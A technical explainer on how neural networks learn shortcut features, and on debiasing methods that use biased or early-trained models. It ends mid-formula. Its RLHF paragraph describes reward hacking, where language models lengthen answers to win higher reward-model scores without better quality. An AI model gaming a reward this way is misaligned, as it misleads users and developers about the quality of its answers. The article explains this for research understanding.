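# Using biased models and disagreeing ensembles to expose and remove learned shortcuts

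## Why do networks learn shortcuts, and why is it predictable which ones?

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples, and in most datasets more than one feature correlates with the label. A shortcut, or spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment. The intended feature is the one the designers want the model to rely on. Networks often learn the shortcut instead, and they do so regularly enough that researchers can often guess beforehand which feature it will be. Two families of methods exploit this regularity. In one, researchers train an auxiliary model that is bound to rely on the shortcut, then use its mistakes to train a second model. In the other, they train several models to fit the labelled data but disagree on new inputs.

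In a standard example, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) combined photographs of birds and landscapes and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The network, a common image model called ResNet50, correctly classified 97.3% of new images drawn in the same proportions, but its accuracy fell to 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background because it had largely learned to classify the background.

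The other example comes from the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, which is meant to give higher scores to answers that people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, 2023) found that the scores of such reward models correlate strongly with answer length, and that most of the gain in reward during training came from longer answers. Padding an answer is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score from a reward model without the quality that the score was meant to measure.

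Both models came out of standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

minimise (1/n) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Training counts every example equally, so the common kinds of example largely decide what the network learns. Call a training example aligned if the shortcut gives the right label for it, and conflicting if the shortcut gives the wrong one. A waterbird on water is aligned and a waterbird on land is conflicting. For a reward model that favors longer answers, a pair is aligned if people preferred the longer answer and conflicting if they preferred the shorter one. A classifier that got all 56 waterbirds on land wrong would lose little more than one percentage point of training accuracy. Average accuracy hides the problem for the same reason, so researchers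 also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group when the test data is split by every combination of label and shortcut value.

### Simplicity bias

A network that uses the shortcut makes few training errors because conflicting examples are rare. But this does not explain why it uses the background instead of the bird's shape, which predicts the label better because the background is sometimes misleading. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the easiest predictive feature and neglect harder ones.

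*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives a testable definition of a feature's simplicity, which is the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. If all positive examples lie to the right of a threshold and all negative ones to the left, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

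Shah and colleagues' best-known experiment combines images from two collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each image in the first class has a zero above a car, and each image in the second has a one above a truck. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart, but the digits are much easier to distinguish. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these composites, and all four reached 100% accuracy.

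To find out which half the networks were using, the experimenters randomised one half at a time. They first kept the photograph and replaced the digit with a random one. The networks' logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities) were shuffled between the two classes, and the ranking of examples fell to chance. When the experimenters instead kept the digit and randomised the photograph, the logits barely changed. A network was about as confident when the photograph showed a truck, even if every training image of that class had shown a car.

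The digit was more accurate as well as simpler, because a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right. Its accuracy could also explain why networks relied on it. Shah and colleagues tested this with synthetic data in which one simple coordinate predicts the label 95% of the time, while each of the others predicts it perfectly but requires a boundary of six pieces. Fully connected networks of six sizes reached about 95% test accuracy, which fell to 50% when the simple coordinate was randomised. With that coordinate removed, the same networks reached 100%. So the networks had the capacity and the data to learn the better features, but the presence of an easier, less accurate one kept them from doing so. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not change the result.

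The shortcut is also predictable because different networks tend to rely on the same feature. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all used the same simple coordinate in the synthetic data. Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks did not help, because the ensemble still ignored the complex features. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) extended the test to images made of four blocks, each from a different image collection and each predictive of the label. They trained 32 models at a time, repeated this five times, and tried several popular regularisers (penalties and other methods for improving generalisation). Every model used the MNIST digit and did no better than chance when only one of the other blocks was informative.

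All this evidence comes from data that researchers constructed for the purpose. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that experimenters use composite data with easily named features because no general and rigorous definition of a feature exists. They supply a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. For photographs and text, nobody can count how many pieces a decision boundary based on "background" or "length" would need, so it remains a plausible hypothesis that real shortcuts are simple in this sense.

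### One gradient step by hand

Why should the easy feature win? A model small enough to work out on paper shows the mechanism. It comes from an appendix of Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. The label y is +1 or −1. The shortcut a is also +1 or −1, and it agrees with y with probability α. Each input consists of two numbers,

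x = (β_c y, β_s a),

where β_c is the strength of the intended feature (c for "core") and β_s the strength of the shortcut. A linear model with weights w_c and w_s gives the output w_c β_c y + w_s β_s a, and a positive output means class +1.

Start with both weights at zero and use the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y · output)). At an output of zero, the slope of this loss with respect to the output is −y/2 for every example. A gradient step of size η therefore moves each weight by η/2 times the average of y multiplied by the corresponding input. For the intended feature this average is β_c, because y · y is always 1. For the shortcut it is β_s times the average of y · a. That product is +1 with probability α and −1 with probability 1 − α, so it averages 2α − 1. After one step the weights are

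w_c = (η/2) β_c and w_s = (η/2) β_s (2α − 1).

Fazla and Hashemi's condition for simplicity bias is β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. In this linear model, that is a comparison of the two weights: it holds exactly when the shortcut has the larger weight after the first step. The prediction, however, depends on each weight times its input, and the input contains the strength a second time. The intended feature contributes (η/2) β_c² to the size of the output and the shortcut contributes (η/2) β_s² (2α − 1). On a conflicting example the two contributions have opposite signs, so the model gets the example wrong after one step if

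β_s² (2α − 1) > β_c².

One condition can hold when the other fails. For example, if α = 0.8, β_c = 1, β_s = 1.5 and η = 2, the intended feature has weight 1 and the shortcut has weight 0.9, so the unsquared condition fails. But the shortcut contributes 1.35 and the intended feature contributes only 1, so the model still misclassifies every conflicting example.

The mismatch arises because β stands for two different quantities. In Fazla and Hashemi's main theorem, which concerns very wide networks, the β's are strengths in the network's tangent kernel, a function that measures how far a training step on one example moves the output on another. With that meaning, the condition does compare how fast the two parts of the output grow. For the linear model, the kernel is the product of two inputs, β_c² y y′ + β_s² a a′, so the theorem's strengths are the squares of the toy model's. *Let Samples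 Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches the squared version by a different argument. It uses a nearly identical data model with β_c fixed at 1 and derives when a conflicting example lies closer to the average of the wrong class than to the average of its own. Rearranged, that condition is β_s²(2α − 1) > 1.

A network learns a shortcut early if the shortcut is strong enough to make up for the cases in which it is wrong. *Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network. In its model, the easy feature has strength β_e and is present in a share α of the examples, while the hard feature has strength β_d and is always present. If α^(1/3) β_e > β_d, gradient descent learns the easy feature first and leaves the hard one near its starting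 level. An easy feature that occurs in only half the examples is therefore still learned first if it is more than about 26% stronger. These results don't provide a way to measure a feature's strength in a real photograph. Fazla and Hashemi leave it as an unknown quantity, so in practice predicting which shortcut a network will learn depends on experience with similar data.

The theorem also implies that, while its condition holds, the expected loss early in training falls below log 2 on aligned examples and rises above it on conflicting ones. Several debiasing methods use this difference. A model that gives both classes equal probability has a loss of log 2, so for a while the network does worse than chance on the conflicting examples. An experiment that Sagawa and colleagues ran for another purpose fits this well. When they stopped standard training on the bird images after a few passes,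 average test accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. They saw no such drop on a language task (66.0% with early stopping, 65.7% without), so the pattern does not hold for every task.

The toy model and real networks behave differently later in training. In the toy model, the aligned examples soon have little loss, so the conflicting ones dominate the gradient and pull the shortcut's weight back down. With enough steps, the linear model puts almost all its weight on the intended feature, as long as some examples conflict. The networks of Sagawa and colleagues also eventually fitted the conflicting training images, reaching 100% training accuracy in every group of birds, but their worst-group accuracy on new images was 60.0%. They had fitted those 56 waterbirds in a way that did not generalize to other waterbirds on land.

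### Simple is not the same as wrong

This arithmetic is the same whichever of the two features the designers intended the network to use. Li and colleagues give the example of Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with their class. Colour is the shortcut when the task is to name the digit. If the task is instead to name the colour, a method that treats the simplest feature as spurious will remove the feature the network should use.

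Many researchers regard simplicity bias as the reason networks work at all. A large network can fit its training data in countless ways, most of them useless on new data, and Nguyen and colleagues note the long-standing conjecture that a preference for simple solutions steers training to the useful ones. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes this as the common framing, modeled on Occam's razor, but argues that the bias can also do harm in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, merely because one group is harder to learn than another. Nguyen and colleagues improved accuracy on ordinary test data, where every feature was legitimate, by getting networks to learn the easy and hard features at a more even pace.

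The debiasing methods therefore assume that, for the task at hand, the easy feature is the unwanted one. Teney and colleagues suggest that this is often true because the more complex a task is, the more likely it is that some accidental pattern from data collection is simpler than the thing to be learned. That seems right for judging the quality of an essay, but less obviously right for a simpler task such as detecting a fire alarm in a recording.

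### The datasets that recur

Most experiments on shortcuts use a handful of datasets. Waterbirds is the set of bird images described above, and MNIST-CIFAR is the set of digit-and-photograph composites. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. Its label is hair colour, and gender is a shortcut because few of the blond people in it are men. MultiNLI, or MNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody", so negation became a shortcut. Word overlap is another shortcut in MNLI, and the test set HANS targets it with pairs of sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the lawyer thanked the judge".

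The figures below are those of Sagawa and colleagues, for standard training without early stopping.

| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

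The Waterbirds baseline is somewhat unreliable. Fazla and Hashemi report 81.15% worst-group accuracy for standard training with the two classes weighted equally, about 21 points above the older figure, at nearly the same average accuracy. A method's improvement over standard training therefore depends a good deal on which baseline result is used. Three species labelled as waterbirds are also really landbirds, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), and the error is large enough to distort comparisons of worst-group accuracy.

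### When no example conflicts with the shortcut

Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI all contain a few conflicting examples. With such data, it helps to train a biased model, an auxiliary model built, weakened or stopped early so that it relies on the shortcut. This model tends to get the conflicting examples wrong, so people can use its errors to find them without labeling the backgrounds. The main model, the one kept for use, can then learn more from those examples than from the rest.

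In the composites of digits and photographs, by contrast, every 0 in the training data sits above a car and every 1 above a truck. This is complete correlation, meaning that no labelled example conflicts with the shortcut, and it corresponds to α = 1 in the toy model. The input multiplied by the label is then (β_c, β_s) for every example, so every gradient step points in the same direction and the ratio between the two contributions stays at β_s² to β_c² throughout training. The shortcut's weight never decreases. A biased model doesn't help either, because a model that follows the shortcut makes no mistakes on the labelled data.

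In an example from Teney and colleagues, the shape of a bird and a blue background predict the label equally well. The same labels would also suit a task of recognising the background, and no amount of data of the same kind can settle which task was intended. Unlabelled inputs can supply some of the missing information. For example, if some unlabelled composites show zeros above trucks, a model that relies on the digit and a model that relies on the vehicle will give different answers on them. Training two models to disagree on those images can therefore separate the two features without new labels. Choosing which model to keep still requires at least a little knowledge of what the designers wanted.

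## How does a deliberately weak model teach a stronger one to avoid a shortcut?

The most studied way to learn from a biased model's mistakes is a product of experts, which multiplies the probabilities that two models give to each class and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This amounts to adding the models' logits. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a biased model on the task, in a way that makes it rely on the shortcut.
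2. Freeze it, so that later training does not change it.
3. Train the main model. For each example, add the biased model's logits to the main model's, compute the loss from the sum, and update only the main model.
4. Discard the biased model and use the main model alone.

When the shortcut gives the right label, the biased model already strongly favors that label, so the main model gains little by predicting it too. If the shortcut is wrong, the main model has to use other features to outweigh the biased model's prediction.

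### Why adding logits separates the features

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, justify the procedure with Bayes' rule. Split an input x into the shortcut, x_b, and everything else, x_r. The derivation assumes that the two parts are independent given the label y. For the bird images this means that, among waterbirds, the shape of the bird is unrelated to the background. Bayes' rule, applied with x_r held fixed, gives

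p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x_r) · p(x_b | y, x_r),

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every class". By the independence assumption, the last term is just p(x_b | y). A second use of Bayes' rule turns that into p(y | x_b) p(x_b) / p(y), and p(x_b) drops out because it does not depend on the class. The result is

p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x_r) · p(y | x_b) / p(y).

The designers want p(y | x_r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut. They usually can't train a model for it directly because they have no way to remove the shortcut from a photograph or a sentence. But a biased model can approximate p(y | x_b), the prediction from the shortcut alone. If training then fits the product of the biased model's and main model's predictions to p(y | x), the main model has to supply the remaining factor, p(y | x_r).

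The product of experts leaves out the division by p(y), the class prior. Clark and colleagues give a different reason for each kind of task. In MNLI, the classes are equally common, so the factor is constant. In reading comprehension, their biased models could not easily capture a prior, and in visual question answering, they wanted to remove the prior anyway. The omission matters when some classes are more common than others, because the main model then learns p(y | x_r)/p(y). If one of two classes is three times as common as the other, the main model's log-odds for it are too low by ln 3.

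### A worked example

Suppose there are two equally common classes. The shortcut is right 90% of the time, the intended feature is right 80% of the time, and the two are independent given the label. The shortcut then contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.20, to the log-odds of the class it indicates, and the intended feature contributes ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

When both features point to the same class, the log-odds add up to ln 36, a probability of 97%. When they disagree, the log-odds for the intended feature's answer are ln 4 − ln 9 = ln(4/9), a probability of 4/13, or 31%. This matches the training data, where the features disagree on 26% of examples, with the intended feature right on 8% and the shortcut right on 18%. The best ordinary classifier therefore follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree.

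A frozen biased model now adds ln 9 in favor of the class the shortcut indicates. The best possible sum stays the same, so the main model only has to supply the remaining ln 4. Used alone, the main model gives the intended feature's answer a probability of 80%, whichever class the shortcut indicates.

When the method works, one should expect some loss of accuracy on new data like the training data. On such data, the ordinary classifier is right 90% of the time and the main model 80%. If the shortcut is right only half the time in deployment, the ordinary classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the main model's stays at 80%.

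The example also shows that the result depends heavily on the biased model's confidence. If the biased model gives the shortcut's answer a probability of only 70% instead of the correct 90%, it contributes ln(7/3), and the main model makes up the difference by learning the shortcut with a weight of ln 9 − ln(7/3), or 1.35, nearly as much as the intended feature gets. If the biased model is overconfident and gives 99%, the main model learns a negative weight for the shortcut, ln 9 − ln 99, or −2.40. The main model then gets the answer wrong most of the time when both features point to the same class.

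### What the gradient does

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, work out the effect on a single training example. With two classes, let m be the main model's logit for the positive class and w the frozen biased model's. The pair gives the positive class a probability of σ(m + w), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function. The loss on a positive example is

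L = −log σ(m + w) = −(m + w) + log(1 + exp(m + w)).

The derivative of the last term with respect to m is σ(m + w), so

dL/dm = −(1 − σ(m + w)).

The minus sign means that a training step raises m. The size of the gradient is the probability that the pair still gives to the wrong class. For a main model that starts undecided, at m = 0, it takes these values:

| Biased model on a positive example | w | Size of gradient |
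|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 3 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0 | 0.50 |
| Confident and wrong | −3 | 0.95 |

If the biased model is confident and right, the main model learns almost nothing from the example. If the biased model is undecided, the gradient is the same as in standard training. If it is confident and wrong, the gradient is nearly twice as large, and it stays large even after the main model predicts the right answer. At m = 3, the main model alone gives the right class a probability of 95%, so the gradient in standard training would be close to zero, but with w = −3 it is still 0.5.

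*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) shows that, for any number of classes, the stronger model's gradient on an example vanishes as the biased model approaches certainty in the right label, and equals the standard gradient when the biased model spreads its probability evenly. If the shortcut is completely correlated with the label, the gradient can vanish on every training example.

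Mislabelled examples are a weakness, because a biased model can be confidently wrong on those too. Sanh and colleagues used an existing method to map the MNLI dataset by how their biased model's predictions changed during training. The 10,000 examples on which the model was most confidently wrong lay in the region called hard to learn, where a significant proportion of labels are errors. A product of experts therefore probably gives extra weight to some wrong labels as well as to the useful examples that conflict with the shortcut.

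Adding logits also differs from the simpler method of reweighting examples by the biased model's errors. Clark and colleagues showed this by putting a number at the start of the second sentence in MNLI pairs. The number matched the pair's label only 3% of the time, so it mostly ruled out one of the three labels and left the other two about equally likely. The biased model therefore gave the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, and reweighting gave the examples similar weights. When the number was random at test time, reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, against 68.1% for standard training. The product of experts, which adds the logits, reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained with random numbers from the start.

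### Biased models built by hand

The 2019 methods required researchers to know the shortcut and build a biased model around it. For the word-overlap shortcut that HANS targets, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features, such as the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first. They then trained BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, by multiplying its predicted probabilities by the classifier's. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 67.9%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. Simple reweighting of the training examples did slightly better on HANS, at 69.2%.

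They also built a case that violates the independence assumption. In 80% of the training examples, a number at the start of the second sentence matched the label nine times out of ten. In the other 20% the number was random, and a second marker at the end of the sentence indicated which case applied. The biased model received only the first number, so it was overconfident whenever that number was random. The main model also received the marker, and in those cases it learned to subtract the biased model's prediction. It assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the class indicated by the number, where an unbiased model would assign 33%.

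To deal with this, Clark and colleagues proposed the learned-mixin, which multiplies the biased model's log-probabilities by a non-negative factor g(x) learned for each input. When g = 1, the result is the plain product, and when g = 0, the biased model has no effect. In the same test, the learned-mixin gave the indicated class 34.5%, and overall accuracy was 75.8%, up from 71.9% with the plain product.

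The added freedom lets training set g near zero, in which case the main model can still learn the shortcut. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the biased model's scaled predictions away from an even spread. On a visual question-answering test whose common answers differ from those in training, accuracy was 39.2% with standard training, 39.9% with the plain product, 48.7% with the learned-mixin and about 52% with the penalty. But they tuned the penalty's strength on the test sets, choosing values from 0.005 to 2 across tasks. Someone facing an unknown shift could not do this, so the result with the penalty is best read as an upper estimate.

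He and colleagues arrived at the plain product independently through residual fitting, in which the second model learns what the first leaves unexplained. They tried three biased models for language inference: one that read only the second sentence, one that ignored word order, and one that used handcrafted features such as negation and word overlap. On MNLI these scored 52.5%, 66.1% and 65.4%, compared with 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. They caution that shortcuts don't account for all of this accuracy, because even an unordered set of words carries some of a sentence's meaning. For the same reason, they did not try to delete the suspect features. Removing "not" would change a sentence's meaning, and the problem is the word's association with one label.

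Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained both models at the same time. The biased model can share the main model's sentence encoder, but the biased model's own loss does not update the shared part, since that would teach the encoder the shortcut. They also proposed the debiased focal loss,

−(1 − b)^γ log p,

where b and p are the probabilities that the biased and main models give to the right label. With γ = 2, their choice throughout, an example on which b = 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight and one on which b = 0.1 keeps 81%. Confident errors keep nearly their full weight but get no extra push.

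Both losses were tested on fact verification, where a model judges whether evidence supports a claim. The biased model read only the claim. On test data balanced so that the claim alone is useless, BERT rose from 56.5% to 64.0% with the focal loss and to 66.3% with the product of experts.

### Biased models that find the shortcut themselves

To build a biased model by hand, someone must first find the dataset's shortcuts. In 2020 two groups avoided this step by relying on simplicity bias. A model that has seen little data, or has little capacity, should learn the easy features and not much else.

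In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) made a biased model by limiting its training data. They first tested the idea by adding a number to 30% of MNLI examples that matched the label in 60% to 90% of those cases. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples with the right number and almost 0% on those with the wrong one. Its predictions at that point were not confident enough for it to serve as the biased model. Most gave the chosen label a probability of about 40%, when an even split across the three labels would give it 33%. Training for three passes on 2,000 examples produced a more confident model than training for one pass on 5,000.

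For the real task, they trained a copy of the main model on a small random subset and had it predict the labels of the remaining examples. A product of experts using this biased model scored 68.5% on HANS, compared with 67.9% using the hand-built model of Clark and colleagues and 61.5% with standard training. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%, a larger drop than with the hand-built model.

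The likely reason is that this kind of biased model picks up several easy features at once, including useful ones, so the main model loses more of its training signal. Utama and colleagues therefore gradually weakened the biased model during training by raising its probabilities to a power that falls from 1 toward a chosen minimum, which shrinks its logits in proportion. This brought MNLI back to 81.9% but lowered HANS to 66.8%. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) describes a later variant that derives the biased model from the main model's shallow layers and trains both together.

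Sanh and colleagues instead limited the biased model's capacity. They used TinyBERT, a network with two layers and about 4 million parameters, and trained it on all the data that the main model saw. It reached 67% on MNLI. On HANS it scored 99.8% on pairs where the first sentence entails the second and 0.4% on pairs where it does not, so it answered "entailment" almost every time the words overlapped.

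A weak model can also show people what a shortcut is. Sanh and colleagues collected 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was confident and wrong, and sorted them by hand. TinyBERT had predicted "contradiction" for 46% of them, and nearly all of these (43% of the total) had a negation in the second sentence. It had predicted "entailment" for 51%, and in most of these (also 43% of the total) the two sentences shared at least five words. In one example, the first sentence described a man standing in silence, and TinyBERT labeled the statement that he "didn't say anything" a contradiction.

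The audit found the two shortcuts that earlier researchers had documented. It also found that words with negative sentiment, such as "dull" and "boring", often appeared with a prediction of contradiction, which may be a new shortcut. But the categories came from the existing literature, so the audit is better evidence that a weak model learns known shortcuts than that people would recognise an unfamiliar one among the errors.

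The team also planted a shortcut of known strength. They put a number before the second sentence in 20,000 MNLI examples and varied how often it matched the label. From a match rate of 60% upward, accuracy dropped less with the product of experts than with standard training as the rate rose. The product of experts also lost accuracy as the rate neared 100%, because too few conflicting examples were left. There are 2,000 at a 90% match rate and only 200 at 99%. At 90%, TinyBERT's test accuracy was 0%, although the number was supposedly random at test time. A model that follows a random number should be right a third of the time, so the test numbers probably never matched the label.

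### Did the main model learn to read more carefully?

The main results of Sanh and colleagues, averaged over six runs, are below. Half of the HANS pairs are entailed and half are not, so overall accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two halves. The "hard" MNLI examples are those a model cannot label correctly from the second sentence alone.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, mean | MNLI, hard |
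|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, standard training | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% | 77.0% |
| TinyBERT, standard training | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| BERT-base, product of experts | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| BERT-base, product plus ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% | 77.6% |

Accuracy on non-entailed pairs more than doubled, but the loss on entailed pairs cancelled over half of that gain. Mean accuracy across the two kinds of pair rose by 6.3 points, while accuracy on MNLI fell by about 3 points. These numbers come from the December 2020 manuscript of the paper, which Sanh and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2021. The manuscript contains two inconsistencies. Its text gives the improvement on non-entailed pairs as 24%, while its table gives 29.7 points, and a breakdown by type of pair averages 54.6% instead of 56.4%.

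An independent rerun supports the overall gain. In *Guide the Learner*, Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023) ran the published code six times and got 68.0% on HANS, against 62.9% for standard training, while the MNLI score fell from 84.7% to 81.1%. Other methods replicated less well. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' jointly trained product of experts scored 63.6% on HANS, within the noise of standard training, although it kept most of its advantage in fact verification.

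The mean may have risen just because the main model answers "entailment" less often, even if it is no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. With standard training, BERT answered "entailment" for 98.1% of entailed pairs and 73.3% of non-entailed ones. After training with the product of experts, it did so for 81.1% and 43.6%.

If training had only divided the odds of answering "entailment" by a fixed number, regardless of what the sentences meant, the drop from 98.1% to 81.1% would correspond to dividing them by about 12. The same division would lower the rate on non-entailed pairs from 73.3% to 18%, giving 82% accuracy there, compared with the observed 56.4%. By this rough calculation, a general shift away from answering "entailment" could more than account for the gain on HANS. The calculation is far from conclusive, because real models' scores do not all shift alike and results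 on each half varied by 6 to 8 points between runs. A conclusive test would need to compare the two models at every possible threshold for "entailment" rather than at a single one.

Results on other data were mixed too. The product of experts made no real difference on the hard MNLI examples. When Sanh and colleagues trained with it on SNLI, an older collection of sentence pairs, and tested on other inference datasets, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.1% on science questions but fell from 55.3% to 49.3% on a broad diagnostic set. Accuracy also fell from 81.2% to 78.1% on the hard part of SNLI, even though that set is meant to defeat a shortcut.

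### When the biased model knows too much

The procedure assumes that the biased model has learned the shortcut and little else. If it has also learned the intended feature, it contributes both ln 9 and ln 4 in the worked example. Their sum already fits the data, so the best main model always answers 50%.

In practice the outcome can be worse. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT with larger biased models of up to 41 million parameters. As the biased model grew, the main model at first did better on HANS and slightly worse on MNLI. With the largest biased model, the main model scored 97% on non-entailed HANS pairs but 3% on entailed pairs and 28% on MNLI. Its mean on HANS was 50%, no better than chance, and on MNLI it did worse than always guessing the most common label.

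Sanh and colleagues explain that a larger biased model is confident and right on more examples, so the main model gets little gradient from most of the data. Overconfidence probably adds to the problem. A large network becomes more confident on its training examples than its accuracy on new ones justifies, and the main model compensates by favoring other answers. Clark and colleagues warn against letting the biased model overfit, and Utama and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the biased model's predictions on examples it never saw.

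The biased model's capacity must therefore be chosen carefully, and accuracy on ordinary test data is not enough to guide the choice. Within limits, a stronger biased model improved the main model's performance on HANS but lowered it on MNLI, so a designer who looked only at MNLI would choose the weakest biased model available. HANS exists because researchers already knew about the word-overlap shortcut. No such test set exists for an unknown shortcut, so a biased model that requires no knowledge of the shortcut loses part of its advantage.

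One remedy is to add back some of the ordinary loss, computed from the main model alone. Sanh and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.3, against 1 for the product of experts. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on MNLI and lowered the mean HANS score by less than a point (last row of the table). In reading comprehension, the product of experts alone had cut the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 88.7 to 83.1, and had raised it only from 54.0 to 54.9 on passages with a misleading sentence added. Adding the ordinary loss improved both scores, to 86.5 and 56.8. Sanh and colleagues suspect that TinyBERT had picked up more useful information on this task, so that removing all of it did harm.

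Modarressi and colleagues vary the mix of product-of-experts loss and ordinary loss from example to example, rather than applying the ordinary loss equally to all of them. They argue that a correct answer from the biased model does not prove that the main model is using the shortcut, because the main model may have reached that answer another way. To check, they measure how strongly each word influences each model's prediction by multiplying the gradient at the word's input by the input itself. The loss is mostly the product of experts when the two models rely on similar words, and mostly the ordinary loss when they rely on different words, which lets the main model learn from the example as usual.

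On HANS, this method matched the plain product of experts at 68.1%, and it kept more accuracy on MNLI (82.8% against 81.1%). On the balanced fact-verification test, it scored 67.0%, against 65.2% without the word comparison, but results varied by about 2 points between runs. The evidence for the extra step is therefore modest. The step also can't detect cases where the two models rely on the same words for different reasons, as they might with a negation that matters to the meaning.

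### A test from 2026

The experiments of 2019 to 2023 used BERT-base and similar networks, which are tiny by current standards. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, April 2026) used an even smaller network, ELECTRA-small, which has 14 million parameters, and trained it on the 549,367 labelled training pairs of SNLI. The biased model had the same architecture but read only the second sentence of each pair. Product-of-experts training gave 89.1% accuracy, against 89.3% for standard training, and reduced the share of answers that agreed with the biased model from 49.85% to 45.0%.

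Mathew multiplies each example's loss by a weight that falls as the biased model becomes more confident in its predicted label, whether or not that label is right. Despite the paper's title, this is not a product of experts, which would give the biased model's confident errors more influence. The main model learns most from examples where the shortcut leads the biased model to a confident wrong answer, so reducing their weight may be one reason accuracy hardly changed.

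The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. Mathew gives the biased model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in others. The higher number cannot be right for the model in the comparison, because two models with accuracies of 57.7% and 89.1% must both be right, and so agree, on at least 46.8% of examples, which is more than the reported agreement of 45.0%. If the lower number is right, a flawless model would agree with the biased model 45.8% of the time, so 45.0% is about what we would expect from a model that ignored the shortcut. But a few extra errors elsewhere could also produce that figure.

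The graph that supports the choice of weighting strength is labelled as simulated. The reported weights also do not match the formula. For confidences of 0.38 and 0.91, the formula gives weights that differ by a factor of less than 4, but the study lists 2.74 and 0.27, which differ by a factor of 10. On 150 test pairs with both a negation and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, or about six more correct answers. The study provides little evidence on how well a true product of experts would work with a newer model.

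## How does upweighting an early model's mistakes work?

A simpler approach than adding logits is to record only which examples the biased model gets wrong, then give those more weight when training the main model. The mistakes stand in for group labels, such as the background of each bird photograph. Group labels are expensive to collect, and writing them requires already knowing about the shortcut.

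The approach works only while the biased model still follows the shortcut. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tracked the loss on aligned and conflicting examples during standard training. The loss on aligned examples quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only after that point.

The pattern also requires the shortcut to be the easier feature to learn. Nam and colleagues used a version of Colored-MNIST in which 99% of the training digits had the colour usually paired with them. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images where digit and colour were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When they instead trained a network to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading feature, it scored 99.97%, compared with 100% without the correlation. Its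 losses on aligned and conflicting examples were almost the same throughout training, so an early model's mistakes would not have helped identify the conflicting examples.

### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues train the two models side by side. For each batch of examples, the procedure is:

1. Update the biased model with a loss that favors examples it already gets right.
2. Compute a weight for each example from the two models' losses.
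3. Update the main model with the ordinary loss multiplied by these weights.

The biased model's loss is called generalized cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q)/q,

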